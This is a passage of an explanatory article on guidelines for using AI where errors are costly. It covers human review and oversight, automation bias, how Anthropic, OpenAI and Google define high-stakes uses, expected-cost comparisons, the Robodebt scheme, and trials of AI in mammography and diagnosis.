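# Guidelines for Using AI Where Errors Are Costly: Limits on Use, Checks on Outputs and Human Accountability

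## The guidance and the words it uses

Guidelines for using artificial intelligence where errors are costly are rules of conduct for people who build, buy or work with AI systems in fields such as medicine, law, public benefits, employment, software and the military. Governments, companies and professional societies write them. They matter most for high-stakes uses, meaning uses in which a single error, or many small ones together, can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights, livelihood or safety. The guidelines vary a good deal in length and tone, but they keep returning to three rules:

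1. Do not use AI where its errors would cost too much.
2. Inspect what the system produces, and keep track of its errors.
3. Make a human being answer for the result.

Three texts, none of them law, give a fair idea of the range of guidance. The newest is a set of short pages in the online manual that Scottish public bodies use to design digital services. Fairless (2026), in *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector*, addressed them to policy teams, operational staff and senior managers as well as technical specialists, and promised additions as the technology changes. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is design advice from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, which updated it in 2021. Its recurring example is a jogging app. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, an October 2023 policy statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics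 Society (HFES), contains eleven recommendations. HFES is an association of more than 3,000 psychologists, engineers and others who study how people work with machines.

### The three rules as written

The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states the rule against use most bluntly: "Do not rely on AI where decisions cannot be explained or properly reviewed." The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* lists questions for staff to settle before they start, including whether a simpler solution would do and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It also reminds them that "choosing not to use AI can be the right decision".

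Google PAIR lists situations where AI is "probably not better" than hand-written rules, including those where errors have very serious consequences and AI would raise the success rate only slightly. Its example is a navigation guide that suggests an off-road route to save a few seconds. The harm of stranding one car outweighs the time saved on a great many trips.

In 2023, HFES set conditions for using AI in safety-critical work such as flying, driving and healthcare, but did not advise keeping it out of any field altogether. The conditions were realistic tests with representative users, a safe state to fall back on when the system fails, and, for systems that run without an operator, certification that they are at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired humans. By March 2026, amid a dispute over military AI, HFES had taken a stricter position. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), it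 urged Congress to prohibit AI systems in defense, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transportation unless they meet conditions on testing, security and human control.

These tests can give different results. A system that rarely errs but whose reasons nobody can reconstruct might pass Google's comparison but would fail the Scottish test.

The texts agree more on checking. The Scottish Government tells staff not to assume that outputs are correct and to validate them before use. Its *Using large language models (LLMs)*, which covers the systems behind chatbots, tells them to treat a response as a first draft and check its facts against trusted sources. Google PAIR's *Be accountable for errors* addresses an earlier stage, saying that designers should plan from early in development for inevitable bad predictions and should know the consequences of each kind for the user.

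Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure* uses the term "background errors" for errors that neither the system nor the user detects, as when a search engine returns a false answer to someone who cannot tell it is false. User complaints will not reveal these errors, so PAIR asks for a dedicated quality process to find them. HFES says that before a safety-critical system goes into use, its developers should have to demonstrate that human operators can notice its failures and take control in the time available, even when those operators are bored or busy with something else.

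The guidelines differ mainly on who is accountable. The Scottish Government tells public bodies that "people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions," and that using AI does not reduce a body's responsibility for decisions made through its service. HFES wants developers to assume liability for how their systems perform, and considers it inappropriate to hold users accountable for that performance when they often have little understanding of where a system fails. Google PAIR more modestly wants product teams to take responsibility for errors by explaining the system, providing manual controls and giving customers a person to talk to.

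Distinguishing accountability from liability resolves part of this conflict. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and justify an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A council can owe a family an explanation for a refused benefit while the software company owes the council money for the defect that caused the refusal. The Scottish Government's *Procure AI products and services* accordingly lists "who remains accountable for decisions" among the things a public body should understand before choosing a supplier.

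Even with that distinction, HFES has a point, because a caseworker who cannot see why a system gave an applicant a low score cannot justify the score to anybody. Scottish guidance requires that the people responsible for a service can understand, challenge and override its outputs. The Scottish Government's *Develop and manage AI systems* adds that they need to know how to do so, with training where necessary. HFES would have the developer provide the training and repeat it every time the software changes.

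### Where the rules came from

The best-known precursor of the accountability rule is a slide that reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore "never make a management decision". People usually attribute it to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post. The person who posted it said it came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, but this is weak evidence against the attribution because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

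Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the slogan to "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability*, more carefully calls it hard to track down. The slide may well be genuine, but the evidence for its date is one image and one person's word.

Whatever its origin, the slide's argument is that a computer should not make decisions because nobody can hold it accountable. Today's guidance mostly keeps the premise but allows a computer to sort, draft and advise, and sometimes to decide, provided that an identifiable person is accountable for the results.

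The worry about checking has a better-documented history in research on industrial automation. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on process plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that designers who think of the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails, and people do both badly.

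Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

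Taking over is harder because the operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. That takes more skill than normal, and the operator's skills have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

A problem of logic underlies both. Management installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought that a person could at most judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable overall. To check them in detail, the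 person would need the computer to use methods and a pace that a human can follow, even if a faster method exists. This requirement is an early form of the demand for explainable AI.

The 1983 paper also contains an engineer's version of the rule against use. Some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond, so they need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible, the process "should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable".

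Forty years later, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) applied the argument to AI. Its central claim, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum, is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley cites a study of major air carriers that found 26 automation-related accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. There is no matching count of the accidents that automation prevented, and Endsley grants that automation can improve routine performance even as it makes the rare failure more catastrophic.

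Endsley adds that machine learning makes the overseer's job harder because even developers often cannot tell which features of a situation a system relies on, and because the system's behaviour can change with each update. One of the paper's five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", described the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is now out of date. The conundrum holds up better because it is a prediction that oversight gets worse as the systems improve.

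### The vocabulary

An *output* is anything an AI system produces, whether a prediction, a score, a text, a recommendation or an action. A weather app's 70% chance of rain is an output, and so is a command that keeps a garden sprinkler off. The Scottish Government defines AI as systems that use data to generate outputs. Its guidance covers live services, systems still being tested and products from suppliers.

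A system that sorts cases into yes and no can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong yes, such as a smoke alarm going off over burnt toast. A *false negative* is a wrong no, such as the alarm staying silent during a kitchen fire. Google PAIR cautions designers against weighing the two equally by default, because their consequences are seldom equal. A fire alarm that stays silent can lead to deaths, whereas a listener who gets a bad song recommendation can skip the song. Designers have to trade one error off against the other, because a more sensitive alarm detects more fires but also gives more false alarms.

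Systems that write text can also produce *fabricated content*, which many people call hallucination and the Scottish Government defines as answers that sound right but are not true. For example, a chatbot asked for a restaurant's telephone number may give one that looks real but belongs to nobody. Endsley argues that the more natural a system's language is, the less able people are to judge how far to trust it.

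The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work. If a hotel answers its guests' emails with a translation program, the software company is the provider and the hotel is the deployer. The guest is neither. A hotel chain that built its own program would be both. The EU AI Act gives the two roles different duties. Much of the disagreement over who should answer for errors arises because Google writes for people in the provider's position, the Scottish Government mainly for deployers, and HFES on behalf of the operators at the controls.

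*Human review* means that a person examines one output before anyone relies on it or carries it out. Reading a machine-translated email before sending it is human review. *Human oversight* is the broader arrangement in which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. A driver using cruise control exercises oversight by watching the road and keeping a foot near the brake, without approving each change of speed.

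Those two examples also show the difference between a person who must approve and a person who may intervene. Engineers often call the approver "in the loop" and the watcher "on the loop". They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A bank that asks a customer to confirm each payment will send no money until the customer replies. If the bank pays at once and lets the customer cancel within the hour, an inattentive customer in effect agrees to every payment. Approval is slower and requires someone's attention for every output. Watching scales much better, but it depends on the kind of vigilance that Bainbridge found people could not sustain.

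These terms are not used consistently. Google PAIR uses "human-in-the-loop" for oversight in general, including a button that undoes an action afterwards. Human-factors researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when the operator has lost track of the situation, which can happen to someone whose formal job is to be "on the loop".

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. A familiar example is a driver who follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. This differs from a lapse of attention because the driver may have seen the sign. *Hold AI to a Higher Standard*, a set of lessons from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, says one cause is that people assume a machine is more impartial and less fallible than they are. According to HFES, people anchor on the system's recommendation and only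 then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so their judgement is never independent of the output they are reviewing. Experimenters have measured how often automation bias leads people into error.

### Why the rules need one another

A person can answer for an output only if somebody can check it. Otherwise, signing off on the decision is a formality, and the signer takes the blame for an error no one could have caught. Where checking is impossible, the remaining protection is to limit the system's use. However, people can often test a system on thousands of cases with known answers even when they cannot check its next output in time. HFES relies on such testing when it asks for certification of driverless vehicles. Whoever puts such a vehicle on the road answers for that decision and for the test results behind it, because nobody approves each of the vehicle's actions.

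## What makes a use high-stakes

Before applying the three rules, somebody has to decide which uses are high-stakes. This depends on *error cost*, the total harm that an undetected error causes, whoever bears it. Error cost has six dimensions, and a use can be harmless on one and dangerous on another.

*Severity* is how badly an error hurts each person it affects. A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, while a wrong drug dose can kill. *Reversibility* is how far anyone can undo the harm. A bank can refund a mistaken charge the same day, but a family evicted by mistake may be unable to return because the landlord has let the home to someone else.

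The *number of people affected* and the *speed of spread* are bigger worries with software than with human work. A clerk misreads one file at a time, and the next clerk will probably make a different mistake. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so if it misreads one kind of payslip, it may do so for everyone who has that kind. A system that acts on its own outputs can repeat the error thousands of times over a weekend.

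The *chance of catching an error in time* determines how many errors do harm. An accountant who spots a wrong figure before filing a tax return loses ten minutes, but one who spots it two years later may face a penalty. Wrongful refusals are especially hard to detect. If a screening program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant rarely learns of the error, and the employer never sees how well the applicant would have worked.

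The last dimension is whether the people harmed *chose the risk*. An investor who lets a program pick shares has chosen it, but a tenant whose landlord uses a program to rank applications has not, and may not know the program exists. Consent affects whether anyone was entitled to run the risk, though it doesn't make the loss smaller.

Several of these dimensions multiply. Suppose a system handles 200,000 cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and staff catch 80% of the errors in time. That leaves 400 uncaught errors. If each costs somebody £5, the yearly harm is £2,000. If each costs somebody a month's rent of £900, the yearly harm is £360,000, not counting what happens to people who then cannot pay their rent.

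The stakes depend on how a model is used as well as the model itself. A hospital could use the same language model to write directions to the car park and to rank patients on a surgical waiting list, with the same error rate in both jobs. A visitor given wrong directions can ask at the front desk, but a patient ranked too low waits longer in pain and has no way of knowing why.

### Lists of sectors and tests of consequences

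Rule-writers define high-stakes uses in two main ways. One is to list sectors, such as medicine, credit and housing. A list is easy to apply before a system exists, and two people who apply it will usually agree. But a list that includes "healthcare" also covers a tool that gives directions to a hospital car park, and it omits any harmful use that its writers did not foresee.

The alternative to listing high-stakes fields is to consider how an error would affect people. This test excludes low-risk uses in listed fields and can catch dangerous ones elsewhere. However, it relies on a prediction, usually made by the organisation that wants to use the system and so has a reason to be optimistic. Such tests also tend to be based on the effect on one person, so they can miss small harms to many people.

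Most definitions combine lists of uses with tests based on effects. The EU AI Act's high-risk category relies mainly on lists, whereas the United States government's high-impact category starts from an output's effects. AI companies' general usage rules are less well known than either, but they already bind many deployers by contract. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote theirs in late 2026, and the new texts show how hard it is to define high-stakes uses.

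### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the use of its Claude models, is the more detailed of the two. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It lists eleven areas of high-risk recommendation but covers only particular acts within each.

In law, medicine and finance, the acts are mostly kinds of advice, such as telling someone what to do in a specific legal matter, recommending a dose or suggesting which fund to buy. The other eight areas mostly concern decisions about a person:

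- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to healthcare
- public benefits and services
- legal status and adjudication, which includes asylum claims and arbitration

The policy's employment category covers changing a worker's shifts as well as hiring and firing. Its education category covers grading an exam that determines admission, unless the exam is multiple choice. Criminal justice is not among the eleven because Anthropic bans anyone from using Claude to make or even suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone.

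The policy imposes two duties in the eleven areas. First, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the advice or decision before anyone delivers it or carries it out, and must have the authority to change it. The policy does not define a meaningful review. A reviewer is qualified if they have enough training or experience in the field to judge the output, and they need a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. Second, the deployer must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped to produce it.

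Anthropic asks for oversight instead of review when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and can move through space where people may be present, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as alarms, or run industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Claude.

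Limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and the like must be built into the equipment itself, or into a controller that works independently of the model's output, so that they hold even when no one is paying attention. If the model's output calls for ten times the safe dose, the infusion pump's own limit still caps what the patient receives. This helps with the problem Bainbridge described, that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The limits don't prevent harmful actions that fall within them, such as giving a normal dose of a drug to which the patient is allergic.

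The exclusions separate high-stakes from low-stakes uses within each area. General information does not count as high-stakes unless someone applies it to an individual's circumstances, so Claude can explain how eviction law works without a lawyer's review. The rules also exclude internal drafts and research, business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual, and household devices that could cause discomfort or inconvenience at worst.

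Another exclusion covers fixed rules and formulas that the model applies without judging the individual. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the dimensions of harm from errors. If a benefits office gives the model a formula with the wrong income threshold, the mistake could affect every claimant within a day, even though the model exercises no judgement.

### The exemption for favourable decisions

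Anthropic also waives human review for some good news. Where the law permits, a deployer may act at once on an output that is wholly favourable to the person, in four cases:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

The case for this exemption is strong because a wrongful refusal can leave a sick person without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money, and the organisation that chose to automate bears most of that cost. Skipping the review also gets help to people sooner.

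Still, error cost includes harm to everyone. Other policyholders pay for false claims through their premiums. A mistaken decision in someone's favour can also harm that person later, because a benefits office that discovers an overpayment may demand the money back after they have spent it.

The exemption does not extend to credit, housing or employment. The policy does not explain why, but there are good reasons. Approving a loan that a careful lender would have refused can ruin the borrower, and when several people apply for one flat, accepting one means rejecting the rest.

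### OpenAI's and Google's definitions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action can be a decision, a payment or the filing of a form. It counts as high-stakes if it materially affects someone's important interests, such as their safety, their legal rights or their ability to get essential services. The policies name twelve sensitive areas, from critical infrastructure to migration, but introduce them with "such as", so other areas can count too.

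The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, from October 2025, referred to "high-stakes decisions" and included only the list. The word "decision" suits a system that scores loan applications better than it suits an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks through other software. An agent can file a visa form with the wrong date or send a payment twice without deciding anything about anyone. OpenAI had already begun to address this in *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which told users not to automate actions such as stock trading.

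OpenAI does not say what qualifications the reviewer needs. Its rule on high-stakes actions does not require notifying the person affected or exempt favourable decisions. An insurer that automatically pays a large claim in full therefore complies with Anthropic's review rule but arguably breaks OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its personal agents, which it calls dots, responsible for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Users therefore have to judge how serious the consequences of an error could be.

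OpenAI has also changed its separate rule on licensed advice. The October 2025 version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) called that reading inaccurate, since ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. Lawyers interviewed for the article thought OpenAI was trying to shift liability to its users, and one expected the rule to hurt people who represent themselves in court.

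The November 2026 wording instead applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own tenancy dispute no longer appears to break the rule. A company that sells a tenancy-advice bot must involve a licensed professional. OpenAI also forbids anyone to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

OpenAI's usage policies allow high-stakes medical actions after human review, but its service terms say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The same terms tell clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and not to rely primarily on it in decisions about a patient.

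Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was still in force in August 2026. In high-risk domains, it bars automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" unless a human supervises them. It gives employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples of these domains. The word "detrimental" creates a broad exemption for favourable decisions. Supervision also seems to be a weaker requirement than review, because someone can supervise a system without looking at each output.

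In September 2024, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* referred to automated decisions in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, which is closer to a sector list. When Google rewrote the text in December 2024, it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was adding no new policies and not changing enforcement. On its face, though, the newer sentence covers fewer decisions.

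### What changed at Anthropic, and how companies enforce the rules

Anthropic introduced its high-risk requirements in 2024, explaining in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. The first list of high-risk uses, in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), had seven broad categories and covered any integration "related to" matters such as legal interpretation or financial decisions.

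A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. That left some doubt about whether they covered a ranking of job candidates that only the recruiter sees. The 2026 text removes the doubt by listing candidate ranking explicitly.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the latest changes as clarifications. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, an article for a German AI news site, Cornelißen (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that the duties of review and disclosure have not changed. The old clause, preserved in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, suggests that they have. It required deployers to disclose the use of AI only if they presented the model's outputs directly to individuals. Now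 they must also disclose it to the subject of a decision, such as a rejected applicant who never saw any output. The standard for reviewers has arguably loosened, from "a qualified professional in that field" to a person with suitable training or experience.

Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the 2025 policy still required human review and disclosure for automatically generated content published to outside audiences, and that the 2026 policy no longer lists this category. Bans on disinformation remain, but they are aimed mainly at deception. If an automated news story confused a local shopkeeper with a convicted fraudster of the same name by mistake, the harm would be severe, fast to spread and hard to reverse.

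Rijo noticed that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and may now act when it suspects one. Its penalties range from a warning to loss of access. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that Google uses both automated detection and human review, notifies users who break the rules, may restrict those who do so repeatedly, and allows appeals. OpenAI also monitors use and hears appeals.

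Companies publish few figures on violations, and those that exist concern other rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of them. Anthropic can find such requests by examining conversations, but it cannot so easily see whether a bank employee read Claude's credit assessment before refusing a loan, because that happens at the bank. The policies' review requirement therefore depends largely on deployers' honesty.

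### Hard cases

A homeowner claims £10,000 for storm damage, and the insurer's system recommends paying £7,000. Anthropic expressly states that a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions is not wholly favourable, so a qualified person must review the recommendation first. OpenAI's rule also requires this review if the sum is material to the homeowner. But if the homeowner claims only £7,000, not realising that the policy covers another £3,000 of damage, and the system pays in full, the payment looks wholly favourable. Nobody has to review it, and the homeowner may never discover the loss.

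An internal draft can in effect become the decision. Suppose a caseworker asks a model to summarise a disability claimant's file, and the summary omits a letter from the claimant's doctor. A manager reads only the summary and refuses the benefit. Anthropic's rule for high-stakes uses excludes internal summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation, and a human made the decision here, but the error in the summary determined the outcome. If the model had instead drafted the refusal letter and the manager had signed it unread, the draft would have been the recommendation and the signature would not have been a meaningful review. Whether the rule covers a document can therefore depend on how people treat it afterwards. A cautious deployer would ask at the outset whether anyone is likely to check the draft against its sources, and treat it as a decision if not.

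Suppose a doctor has told a patient that she has an irregular heartbeat and prescribed a blood thinner. If she asks a clinic's chatbot what the condition is, Anthropic requires no review of the answer, because a qualified person has already given the diagnosis. If she then asks whether to skip the tablets before a dental appointment, the answer is a recommendation about medication, and a clinician must review it. Both questions can come up in the same conversation, so the clinic needs a way to recognise the second and pass it to a person. Exempting explanations from review is also riskier than it looks, because a patient who is wrongly told that her condition is harmless may stop taking the tablets without asking anyone.

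Many small errors can add up to a large loss. Suppose a model calculating a public heating allowance underpays 100,000 households by £4 a month. Few of them will notice, but together they lose £4.8 million a year. OpenAI and Google both ask about a material effect on a person or on individual rights, and a £4 underpayment might not qualify. Anthropic's list works better here because it covers the amount of a government benefit, however small the error. Even so, a reviewer who examines one award at a time could easily approve a figure that is £4 too low.

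Outside the listed areas, small errors may not be subject to the review requirement. Anthropic counts diffuse harm from machines, such as food poisoning and defective products, but its rules on recommendations apply to one individual at a time. The high-risk requirements therefore apply if Claude controls a factory that produces a bad batch of baby formula, but not if a chatbot gives a million parents the same slightly wrong instructions for mixing formula without referring to a particular child.

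## When the cost of errors should rule a use out

Refusing to use AI because it makes errors helps only if the alternative does less harm. The alternative is usually a busy caseworker or older software, and these make errors too.

### Comparing expected costs

To compare the options, an organisation can work out the expected cost of each one. It lists the ways a decision can go wrong, multiplies the probability of each error by its cost, adds up the results, and then adds what it costs to run the system and check its outputs:

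expected cost per case = (probability of error 1 × its cost) + (probability of error 2 × its cost) + … + cost of running and checking

Suppose a benefits office is thinking of replacing its caseworkers with an AI system. The figures are invented.

| | AI | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 2% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Wrongful grants | 3% of cases | 5% of cases |
| Running and checking | €2 per case | €40 per case |

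A wrongful grant costs €500. Suppose a wrongful denial costs €4,000, counting the claimant's missed rent, debts and time spent appealing. Using AI then costs €97 per case, made up of €80 for wrongful denials, €15 for wrongful grants and €2 in running costs. Using caseworkers costs €125 per case, made up of €60, €25 and €40 respectively. AI is therefore €28 cheaper per case.

That result depends on the €4,000, which is the hardest number to estimate. Leaving wrongful denials aside, AI costs €17 per case and the caseworkers cost €65, so AI is €48 cheaper. But AI wrongly denies an extra 0.5% of cases, so each additional euro of harm per denial reduces that advantage by half a cent. At €9,600 the advantage is gone. Above that, the caseworkers are the better choice, even though they make errors in 6.5% of cases and AI in only 5%. If a denial often leads to eviction, €9,600 of harm is plausible.

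The total error rate is therefore a poor guide to which option is safer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the same point about software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. These cells may make up only 1% to 15% of a sample. If they make up 5%, a program that never recognises one still classifies 95% of the cells correctly but is useless for diagnosis. Gitau adds that even a well-chosen average can hide failures on the abnormal cells most common in aggressive disease. The benefits office has the same problem if its 2% consists mostly of, say, self-employed claimants. It should then do the calculation separately for them.

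The probability of an error is uncertain, as is its cost. If each wrongful denial costs €4,000, AI remains cheaper only if it wrongly denies fewer than 2.7% of cases. An office whose tests cannot distinguish a 2% rate of wrongful denials from a 3% rate does not know which option is cheaper.

Many people dislike putting a price on an eviction, with some reason, because adding everything up allows small savings on many cases to outweigh the ruin of a few people. An office can respond by giving severe harms extra weight, or by capping the rate of wrongful denials whatever the savings. But it cannot really avoid setting a price. If it adopts the AI system on these figures and claims to have minimised total harm, it has in effect valued a wrongful denial at less than €9,600.

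The calculation also has to include delay. If caseworkers take three months to reach a decision and AI takes a day, the harm caused by the longer wait counts against using caseworkers. The office could also let AI handle some cases and send the rest to people.

Costs that fall on outsiders are the easiest to leave out. The office pays for wrongful grants and for running the system, which together cost €17 per case with AI and €65 with caseworkers. Claimants bear most of the cost of wrongful denials, so an office that counts only its own costs will choose AI even if each wrongful denial costs a claimant €100,000.

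### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of this mistake. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme used simple automation without machine learning, but a more sophisticated system applying the same rule would have failed in the same way.

Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held annual figures from employers. Robodebt spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden earnings and to owe money.

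Before Robodebt, staff investigated these mismatches by hand, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from a business that had closed. If the person did not reply or could not find the records, the department could treat the average as the person's actual income and demand repayment. The number of cases it opened rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

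In a 2021 class action judgment, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government dropped the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with existing law, but that the proposal went to the cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change. It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Officials had expected the scheme to save billions, but by the commission's figures it saved about A$406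 million and cost about A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind.

The department could have discovered the problem with Robodebt before it sent any letters. Averaging is wrong for anyone whose income varies, and people with irregular work are the people who move on and off benefits. A test on a few hundred old files with complete payslips would have shown how often averaging produced a false debt. The savings estimates left out the losses of people who owed nothing, and the department relied on those same people to catch the errors.

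### The argument for refusing outright

An expected-cost comparison needs a probability for each error. The argument for refusing a use outright applies where nobody can supply one. It has three premises:

1. Some of the system's errors would do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nobody can show beforehand that those errors will be rare enough.
3. No later check would catch them in time.

The first premise alone is little reason to rule a use out. Ambulance drivers and surgeons also make fatal errors, and nobody proposes doing without them. But after a fatal error, appeals, refunds and apologies come too late, so safeguards must be in place beforehand.

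The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a system saves €28 each time someone uses it, but its worst error costs €50 million. One such error in about 1.8 million uses cancels out all the savings. The deployer can learn almost nothing about a risk that small from 10,000 test cases without an error. Tests are also a poor guide if conditions change afterwards or if somebody is trying to fool the system. And because copies of a model share its weaknesses, they can fail at the same time.

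People are sometimes too quick to rule out an AI system because there is no evidence about its error rate. That evidence may be missing only because nobody has run the tests. When a new drug's side effects are unknown, regulators allow small trials and then larger ones rather than banning it forever. A sound refusal to use an AI system would likewise say what evidence would end it, such as results from a year of running the system alongside the existing staff without acting on its outputs.

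The third premise fails more often than the other two. If a pharmacist checks each prescription, for example, they can catch an error in the AI's output before the patient takes the drug. The premise holds when events move too fast for a check, or when there is time to check but no sign that anything is wrong.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, that the alternative to AI is safer. People tend to leave it unstated because not using AI feels cautious, but in medicine the errors of current practice are often just as irreversible.

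### What not using AI can cost

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which enrolled about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists could also see the spots the system had marked as suspicious.

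Screening with AI detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. To see what screening had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening therefore caught 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed in the AI group and 73.8% of those in the control group. False alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

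The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than a fifth worse, and it did. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

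Still, a health service that rejected this system because a missed cancer can kill would have had no evidence that it was protecting anyone, and its radiologists would have had to do nearly 80% more readings than with the system. The third premise of the argument for refusal is false in this case. The trial does not support screening without a radiologist, since at least one read every mammogram.

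Microsoft found a larger gap between AI and doctors, but its test was less like clinical practice. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

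Physicians' scores depend a lot on how they are allowed to work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues on the same system, physicians who were not allowed to look anything up got about 20% of the journal cases right. In a hospital, a generalist with a baffling case would also call a specialist. Simulated patients also cannot leave out an embarrassing symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan.

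The study also counted correct diagnoses but did not measure harm. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, and the expected harm from using it depends on whether those errors were close to the right answer or would have led to dangerous treatment. But a gap of 47 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and a hospital that keeps such a system away from difficult cases now needs a reason to think its patients are better off. Because a doctor can examine a suggested diagnosis before treating anyone, a reasonable next step would be a trial in which doctors see the system's suggestions, rather than a ban.

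### The use of force

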